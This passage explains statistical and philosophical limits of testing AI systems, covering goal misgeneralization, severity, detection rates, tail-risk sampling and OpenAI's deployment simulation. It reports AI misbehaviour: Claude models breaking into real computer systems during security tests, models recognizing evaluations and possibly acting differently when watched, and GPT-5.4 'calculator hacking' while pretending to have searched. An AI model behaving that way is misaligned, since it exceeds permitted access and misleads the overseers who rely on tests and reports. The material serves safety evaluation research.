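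Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, made a similar mistake without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave it ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before answering".

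More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues found that it prevented the mistake in CoinRun, but designers have to think of the right variation beforehand. Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping several systems that fit the data and asking a person to decide when the systems disagree. D'Amour and colleagues' results give this suggestion some support, since pairs of their classifiers disagreed on 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. But systems trained on the same data may all learn the same wrong rule, and then they won't disagree when the rule fails, so the person won't be asked.

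These experiments date from 2022 or earlier and used systems much weaker than current ones. The researchers designed many of the examples to produce the failure, so the results show that it can happen but don't measure how often.

### Equal performance, different computation

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that such cases have a common cause. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. They conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a widely used, general-purpose system is safe.

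They also offer a theory of which computation a learner will prefer, based on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It compares groups of similar networks by a score,

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures complexity. For large n, a Bayesian learner gives most probability to the group with the lowest score. A simple but less accurate solution can therefore win at first and lose as examples accumulate. If its loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is lower by 10, it stays ahead until about 117,000 examples.

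If both solutions fit the record equally well, the loss terms cancel and the simpler solution is more probable however many examples there are. When the values of λ differ by 2, the odds in its favour are roughly n², or nine million to one after n = 3,000 examples. This helps if the designers intended the simpler solution. In the sphere game, however, following the other player may well be simpler than working out the correct order, and a longer record of the same kind would then increase the odds in favour of following.

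The score is an approximation for Bayesian learners, and ordinary training is not Bayesian. Liam Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 on small transformers that learned to solve families of prediction problems. When the training set contained a moderate variety of problems, the networks first acquired a general method that also worked on new problems, then gradually replaced it with a more complex one specialized to the training problems. This fits the theory and shows that the simpler solution sometimes generalizes better.

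### Looking inside the network

If a network's behaviour fits two rules, the obvious next step is to examine its computation. An assessor of a network is in a better position than someone studying emeralds, because the weights are available and determine how the network responds to every input, including untried ones, although it is difficult to work out what billions of weights do.

Researchers have inspected some small networks and identified the methods they use. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer uses trigonometry to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then showed that networks trained on the same kind of task can arrive at different methods. Inspection can therefore distinguish methods that give the same answers. The difference does not always matter, because in a task this small more than one method can be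 right for every possible input.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the computations in large networks to be less tidy, often a mixture of partial programs and rules of thumb. They also quote Watanabe's warning that checking the weights cannot show whether a network has learned what its designer intended, because many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. This is a good reason not to expect any one weight, or group of weights, to have an obvious meaning. But the warning seems too strong if it means that inspection is useless, since a network's weights do fix its behaviour.

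Inspecting a network helps most when the rival rules would look different inside it. Researchers would have learned little from finding that the sphere agent tracked the other player's position, because it was separately trained to predict that position. An agent that used the other player only as a source of information would also track it. Researchers would learn more by testing whether the record of lost reward influenced where the agent went next. If it did not, the agent would keep following a player that led it to the wrong spheres.

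Such a finding is still a generalization from a limited number of cases. Researchers usually test a proposed mechanism by changing part of the network and observing the effect on a sample of inputs, but another mechanism may take over on inputs outside the sample. Developers can also spoil the evidence by using it to select networks. If they retrain until a network passes an inspection, they may get one that passes for the wrong reasons, just as training can find a rule that fits the examples by luck. Shah and colleagues raise a version of this concern about networks that could deceive the inspection methods.

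Current methods cannot show that a large network contains no rule under which it would leak an address. Inspection is therefore most useful to the company for comparing specific suspicions about which rule the system follows and for designing better tests. For example, if engineers find that the system decides whether to withhold an address partly based on the language of the request, they know to test other languages.

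## Whether a failure would have been seen

Suppose the company sends its system 3,000 requests from British customers and uses a program to search the answers for leaked addresses. The program looks for five-digit postcodes, but British postcodes contain letters. All 3,000 answers pass, and they would have passed even if every one had leaked an address. The philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo hold that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim could easily have failed.

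### Popper on surviving tests

Popper agreed with Hume that no number of observations can justify a general law. He also thought it a mistake to ask how probable a hypothesis is, and proposed asking what tests it has withstood. He called a theory corroborated when it has survived severe tests, meaning tests whose predicted result would be unlikely if the theory were false. One of his examples was the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers found that the sun bends starlight by roughly the amount Einstein had predicted, about twice what physicists could derive from Newton.

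Popper wanted scientists to prefer theories that rule out a great deal. Such theories are less probable, so corroboration is not a kind of probability. The claim that the company's system never fails rules out more than the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, so it cannot be more probable. It is also easier to refute, since one leak is enough. Like Carnap, Popper gave universal laws a probability of zero in an infinite universe, but he concluded that scientists should not aim for high probability.

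Salmon objected that this leaves no basis for prediction, because someone free to choose among all the generalizations that fit a record could predict anything. Popper replied, in a passage quoted in *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020), that we may prefer the highly informative conjectures that have so far stood up to criticism. Salmon thought that if past survival is a reason to rely on a theory tomorrow, Popper is using induction after all, and that otherwise science makes no predictions worth relying on. Salmon seems right. Popper's reply also fails to exclude the rule that the system starts leaking after case 3,000, because that rule is as informative as the rule that it never leaks, and it has survived the same tests.

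Bayesians can keep Popper's advice about choosing tests without accepting his view of probability. If a sound system is certain to pass a test and a faulty one passes one time in 20, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is sound by 20. If a faulty system is also certain to pass, as with the postcode search, the odds do not change.

### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo (2006) accepts Popper's intuition but complains that his followers never showed that any method of testing is severe. She uses the error probabilities of frequentist statistics to fill this gap. According to Mayo (2024), there is evidence for a claim C only to the extent that C has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". That probability is the severity of the test.

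Suppose a system passes n tests, and this is offered as evidence that its failure rate is below p. The severity of the tests is the chance that a system with failure rate p would have failed at least one of them, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Claim about the failure rate | Severity of 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 3% |
| Exactly zero | 0% |

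The first row is the usual 95% bound. The last row is zero because a faulty system may fail too rarely for the tests to expose it.

Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2019) distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. A claim and its denial can both be poorly tested, even though their probabilities must add up to one. The 3,000 tests are a poor test of both the claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 and the claim that it is above.

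She also denies that evidence is a matter of comparing hypotheses. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) states that the better of two poorly warranted hypotheses "is still a poorly warranted hypothesis". For example, 3,000 clean tests are over ten trillion times more probable if the system fails once in 100,000 cases than if it fails once in 100, but they barely check whether the rate is as low as one in 100,000. A careful Bayesian avoids this mistake by including the rates in between.

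The main Bayesian criticism of severity concerns base rates. Most systems from the developer described earlier fail once in 900 uses. When one of this developer's systems passes 3,000 tests, the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses has passed with 95% severity, yet the claim is true of only 22% of the systems that pass. Colin Howson made this objection in 1997, using the example of a test for a rare disease. Mayo replied that the share of true hypotheses in a population does not measure how well anyone has tested a particular one. That is correct, but a company deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how likely the system is to be bad. Severity is the better guide to choosing tests, but an assessor who has data on similar systems should also use that data.

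### When only some failures are noticed

So far, the calculations have assumed that testers notice every failure. Suppose instead that they notice each one with probability s, the detection rate, and never raise a false alarm. A case then goes on record as a failure with probability sp, and the chance that n cases all look clean is (1 − sp)^n. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives sp ≈ 3/n, so the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

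p ≈ 3/(sn)

| Share of failures noticed | 95% upper bound after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 300,000 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

If the company's reviewers notice only one leak in five, its 3,000 tests provide as much evidence as 600 tests in which every leak would be noticed. They no longer rule out a system that would leak 5,000 addresses in a million uses, and their severity as a test of the claim that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses drops from 95% to 45%.

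The company can estimate s by planting leaks among the answers and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 10 out of 50, s is about 20%. If they catch all 50, the rule of three puts the share they miss below about 6%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted leaks resemble real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds they have already thought of.

An average detection rate can also mislead. Suppose the reviewers catch every leak in English and none in languages they cannot read. Their clean record then supports an upper bound of 0.001 on the rate of English leaks and no bound on the rate of leaks in those other languages. The formula would still work if the company knew what share of all leaks were in English, but it cannot estimate that share because it has never seen a leak.

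In 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. Until then, the missed transcripts had added no incidents to the count because nobody had searched them.

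Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but it would be compatible with a detection rate of 47% even if they were a random sample of incidents. They were not, since the researchers knew about them when they designed the search. The first scan also excluded about 98% of the transcripts, so the result depends heavily on whether that scan picks up the right signs.

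### O-ring damage before the Challenger accident

Testers can see a problem every time it occurs and still have a clean record if they don't count it as a failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. The accident began when hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers had found damage to the seals in such joints after 7 of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters they recovered.

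The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, described how NASA officials came to accept this damage. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and officials took each return as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. On one flight, gas eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would have failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry undamaged. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the engineers have misunderstood something.

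Feynman also reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The flight record could not support the managers' figure, because 24 flights without a loss give a 95% upper bound of about 12% per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. The damaged seals were more informative, but they only counted as a warning if someone classed them as failures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the gradual acceptance of such unexpected results the normalization of deviance.

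Some reclassifications are justified, since some oddities are harmless. But NASA called the erosion harmless mainly because no shuttle had yet been lost, which counted the safe flights twice. Suppose the company's testers see 30 answers that give a customer's street without the house number, and decide that these are not leaks. Counting them as leaks would give a failure rate of 1% instead of a clean record. The testers could defend their decision if they had written their definition of a leak before testing, or if they could show that a street name alone does not identify anyone.

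### Failures that end the record

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and in the end wrings its neck. After 100 feedings, Laplace's rule gives the chicken a 99% chance of another, and its confidence is highest on the morning it dies. The rule misleads the chicken because it treats the days as exchangeable. If the farmer kills chickens when they are heavy enough, each meal brings the killing closer. The chicken's own record could not have included an earlier killing, because a chicken can be killed only once. The farmer's records of other chickens include many killings, so someone worried about such failures should look at other systems of the same kind, or at the causes.

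A similar problem may distort estimates of the risk of human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions occur, because nobody is left to record the ones that kill all observers.

A simple model shows how survivors can underestimate the frequency of disasters. Suppose a huge eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Among the generations that survive, the share that had an eruption is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 10% and Q is 50%, survivors find eruptions in only about 5% of past generations, about half the true rate. If Q is zero, they find none, however common eruptions are.

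Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out a second piece of evidence, the survival itself. Suppose a geologist finds 5 eruptions in 100 generations and knows that Q is 50%. Taking survival for granted, the geologist would correct the rate from 5% to about 9.5%. But life is about ten times more likely to last 100 generations if the rate is 5% than if it is 9.5%. The two effects cancel exactly, because the probability of surviving n generations with k eruptions in a given order is P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k, and Q^k does not depend on P. The best estimate of P is therefore still the observed frequency, 5%.

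The dispute is sharpest when every eruption is fatal. Ćirković and colleagues hold that history then deserves no confidence as a guide to the risk. Thomas replies that a long survival is still evidence of a low rate, just as 1,000 tails in a row are evidence that a coin rarely lands heads. He compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet and have lived to 100 without a fatal heart attack. Their survival is strong evidence about the diet if the researcher picked them at random when they were young and all of them reached 100, but it is no evidence if the researcher went looking for centenarians.

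It is hard to settle which study resembles the history of the earth. Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that observers always find themselves on a planet that has been lucky. If there are enough planets, a few will survive even when catastrophes are frequent, so the existence of *some* survivors is weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. Thomas treats the survival of *this* planet as the evidence. He imagines a Martian who watches the earth from safety and could have seen it destroyed. The Martian can learn about the risk from the earth's survival, and Thomas argues that people on earth should reach the same estimate. His case seems stronger, though *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which also rejects the effect, describes its position as extremely uncertain.

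The company can avoid the puzzle because it decides how to collect its record. Suppose one kind of failure crashes the server and erases the log. If an assessor gathers 3,000 surviving logs, none can show that failure, so the detection rate for it is zero. If the assessor instead starts 3,000 sessions and receives 3,000 logs, that is good evidence that no such crash occurred.

### Systems that recognize a test

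A learned system may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognize when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

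*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 in all six models studied. The models therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show that the information affects their answers.

Such measurements depend on the choice of transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats rather than longer coding sessions, compared with 56% of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and every coding session real would be right 62% of the time without recognizing anything about testing. Users of the benchmark can swap in other transcripts, which would help to check whether a model's score depends on this difference.

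A system's recognition that it is being tested matters to an assessor only if it changes the system's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls a system evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of treating the situation as a test were linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

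Suppose the company's system recognizes a share *a* of its tests, never fails on those, and otherwise behaves as it does in use. Only the (1 − a)n tests it doesn't recognize then provide evidence about its failures in use, and the bound becomes 3/((1 − a)n). If *a* were 43%, only 1,710 of the 3,000 tests would count, and the bound would rise from 0.001 to about 0.0018. If the system recognized every test, the record would place no limit on its failures in use. This is the formula for imperfect detection with s = 1 − a, although here the failures don't occur during the tests, so the reviewers miss nothing.

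A system might behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, because it treats the consequences as unreal. In four incidents that Anthropic found, evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If such a belief makes failures more likely, a clean test record is stronger evidence than it looks.

An assessor who could identify the tests that the system did not recognize as tests could base the bound on those alone. But a system may recognize a test without mentioning it, so some recognized tests will be counted as unrecognized. The unrecognized tests may also be the bland ones, in which a failure was never likely.

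### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that the company's own models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they act on aims nobody intended them to have. It argues that severe misalignment of an unknown, pervasive kind is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the details of how the models were trained, and direct tests of their behaviour. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than Anthropic believes.

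Four reasons are much stronger than one if their errors are independent. But a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could undermine both the direct tests and the experience with earlier models, because Anthropic judged those earlier models partly by similar tests.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk from misalignment had indeed been low in July 2026. This was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After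 seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In Mayo's terms, the claim that the models were well aligned had not passed a severe test. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the risk is high. If the methods would have revealed a high risk 95% of the time, a reassuring report lowers that probability to about 1%. If they would have revealed it only half the time, the probability falls only to 11%.

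The argument from limited capability avoids part of this problem, because it holds even for a badly misaligned model if that model is unable to do serious damage. It still relies on tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Developers also have to make the argument again for each more capable model, whereas good evidence of alignment might carry over to some extent.

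Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk from models that automate AI research. METR again found that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for such automation.

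## From tests to deployment

Even if testers would notice every failure, a clean record can mislead them about how the system will perform after deployment. The company will handle over 300 times as many requests as it tested, its customers may start asking for different things, and its engineers will probably update the system.

### One answer and 10,000 answers

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply when someone asks again. Many safety tests record only one answer to each request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much such tests miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without disguising the requests to get past the models' safety training.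 They collected each model's greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
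| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one flag even from a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo-3-7B makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. Even if all of Olmo's flags were mistakes, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would have wrongly flagged only one answer in 50,000, too few to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

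### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers to each of 313 requests is over three million answers per model, which is still too few to measure a probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer. If the original model gives an answer x with probability p(x) and the altered model with probability q(x), the weight is p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers drawn.

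Suppose an altered version of the company's system leaks an address in one answer out of ten, and each leak is 10,000 times as probable as in the original. Among 1,000 answers there will be about 100 leaks. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so together they count as 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 100,000 for the original system. Testing that system directly would take about 100,000 answers to produce one leak.

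Angell and colleagues alter the model by comparing its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the difference to its activity while it writes. Using 1,000 answers per request from the altered model, they generally got estimates of the failure probability close to those from 10,000 answers by the original. They could check this only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, because rarer failures seldom appear in 10,000 answers.

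The altered model must also be able to produce every answer that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the errors that arise when it hardly ever produces some of the original's failures. If the company's altered system often leaks postal addresses but almost never telephone numbers, most runs will contain no telephone number and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally a run will contain one, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift their effort towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in a failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

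Small changes in wording can matter as much as repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round any safeguards. For one request, which asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from one in seven million with the original wording to one in 700 with the most dangerous rewording. One in seven million is far below anything they could check directly, but a test that used only the original wording would almost certainly have missed the problem.

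### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Importance sampling estimates the risk from requests that testers already have. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from requests nobody has sent yet by extrapolating from how quickly risk rises among the most dangerous test requests.

1. For each test query, they find the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no answer has shown it so far.
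2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. They convert this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

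The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

The formula implies that the logarithm of p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one in 100 of the company's test requests has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a leak, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, and the forecast reduces it by another sixth of its current size with each further tenfold increase in n.

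| Riskiest share of requests | Chance of a leak is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 780 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because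 they give developers false confidence.

The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because repeatedly sampling all possible harmful answers took a lot of compute. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed.

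The forecast assumes that the riskiest future queries follow the same trend as the riskiest test queries. If one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a leak, there is a 94% chance that the company's 3,000 tests include no such request. The ten highest scores would then not reflect this risk.

### Tails in black-box models

Outside researchers usually cannot see a commercial model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to answers. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. The paper estimates how often a prompt makes a model generate at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing time.

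For Claude Sonnet 4.6, researchers began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest outputs, all above 878 tokens. They varied these prompts to create a new set whose outputs also passed 878 tokens, then kept the top tenth, which passed 1,719. A third round raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the next set exceeded 20,000. Multiplying these fractions (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.335) gives an estimated chance of about one in 3,000 that a random prompt produces more than 20,000 tokens, from only 3,700 answers. For GPT-5.4, at a different reasoning setting, the estimate was about one in 76.

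These probabilities apply to artificial prompts, each a string of about 40 tokens that a random process selects using a smaller model's vocabulary. When Eshra and colleagues swapped in a different smaller model, some estimates changed by up to 100-fold. They therefore recommend using the figures to compare models on the same prompts, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". To estimate how often customers will see a failure, a developer needs to know how test inputs differ from real ones.

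### When the inputs change

The failure rate in testing is an average. It multiplies the chance of failing on each input by how often that input occurs in testing, then adds up the results. In real use, the chance of failing on a particular input is the same, but the frequencies are different. If no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, no term in the sum can grow by more than a factor of w. Therefore

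failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in testing

After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the company's failure rate in testing is 0.001. If w is 50, the bound in use is 0.05, or 50,000 failures per million requests. The company would need 150,000 clean tests to lower the bound in use to 0.001.

A system can fail much more often in use than in testing. Suppose it fails on every request in Welsh and no others, and Welsh makes up one in 50,000 test requests but one in 1,000 real requests. The failure rate is then 50 times as high in use as in testing, yet 3,000 tests have a 94% chance of including no Welsh requests and therefore showing no failures.

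If the testers draw their requests from a source that never contains Welsh, no value of w is large enough, so the bound no longer applies. Hume's Indian prince, who had never experienced frost, had the same problem. The company can still bound the failure rate if it knows how common the new requests are. If Welsh makes up one real request in 1,000 and everything else is as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 0.001 for the familiar requests plus 0.001 for the Welsh ones, all of which might fail.

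In practice, w is hard to measure. Most requests never recur word for word, so the company has to group them into kinds and assume that its tests represent each kind fairly. This assumption can fail badly. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests, two with the same meaning differed 10,000-fold in estimated risk.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that failures can become much more common after release, either because attackers look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or because of goal misgeneralization. An attacker who finds one such prompt can send it thousands of times, so an input that was almost absent from the tests becomes common in use. A test set of ordinary requests, however large, gives no useful bound on the failure rate under such attacks.

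### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can keep w low by testing a new model on their conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers cut off a real ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. A grading model checks the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about a tool's results. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

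The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who did not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the results apply to a large part of ChatGPT's use but not all of it.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing test made up of challenging prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered only misbehaviours that both methods tested. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

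Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. The simulation predicted all three directions correctly. The lower rates are based on very few cases, but the results show that a model's failure rate in ordinary use can change several-fold while its record on difficult prompts stays clean.

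OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but they were about as accurate as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful for spotting large changes, though before release nobody knows which rates will change.

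Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. But they then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors, and both corrections made the rival methods look better.

### A 21-fold miss

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

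To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4 itself, so that any remaining error could not come from a change in users' requests. Most of the large errors remained. They came from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A test can therefore use the right requests and still mislead because the system's tools behave differently in the test than in deployment.

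This problem is greater for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls on one task. Their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing, and an unreleased model that acts on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding tasks by its employees. A checking model then looked at pairs of real and simulated results. It mistook the simulated result for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation was basic. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original task, the code and past tool responses.

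### Signs of a test, and failures too rare to see

Replayed conversations give a model few clues that it is in a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to tell tests from real use, labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests. It labelled almost 100% of traditional tests correctly. If a model behaved well whenever it could recognize a test, 3,000 replayed conversations would provide about as much evidence as 2,850 real ones, while 3,000 traditional tests would provide almost none. This is a worst case, because a model that can recognize tests when asked may not otherwise check for them.

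If a kind of misbehaviour never appears in a simulation, the straight rule forecasts a rate of zero, and a single case in deployment would make that forecast wrong by an infinite factor. Williams and colleagues avoid this with the Jeffreys prior, which turns K cases in N answers into an estimated rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). If 200,000 answers contain no cases, the estimate is about one in 400,000. But that figure comes from the prior and would be the same whether the true rate was one in a million or one in a billion.

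OpenAI states that its simulation cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs in one in 10 million conversations. In a simulation of a million conversations, such a failure has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once.

The limit is higher still for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put an upper limit of one in 233,000 on the rate of any particular kind, but that assumes auditors would notice it from a single case. They instead assume that auditors are sure to notice a new kind only once it has appeared ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds, which gives a limit of one in 35,000.

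They suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they naturally occur and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not if a new model's abilities lead people to use it in new ways, because the old conversations contain no such requests.

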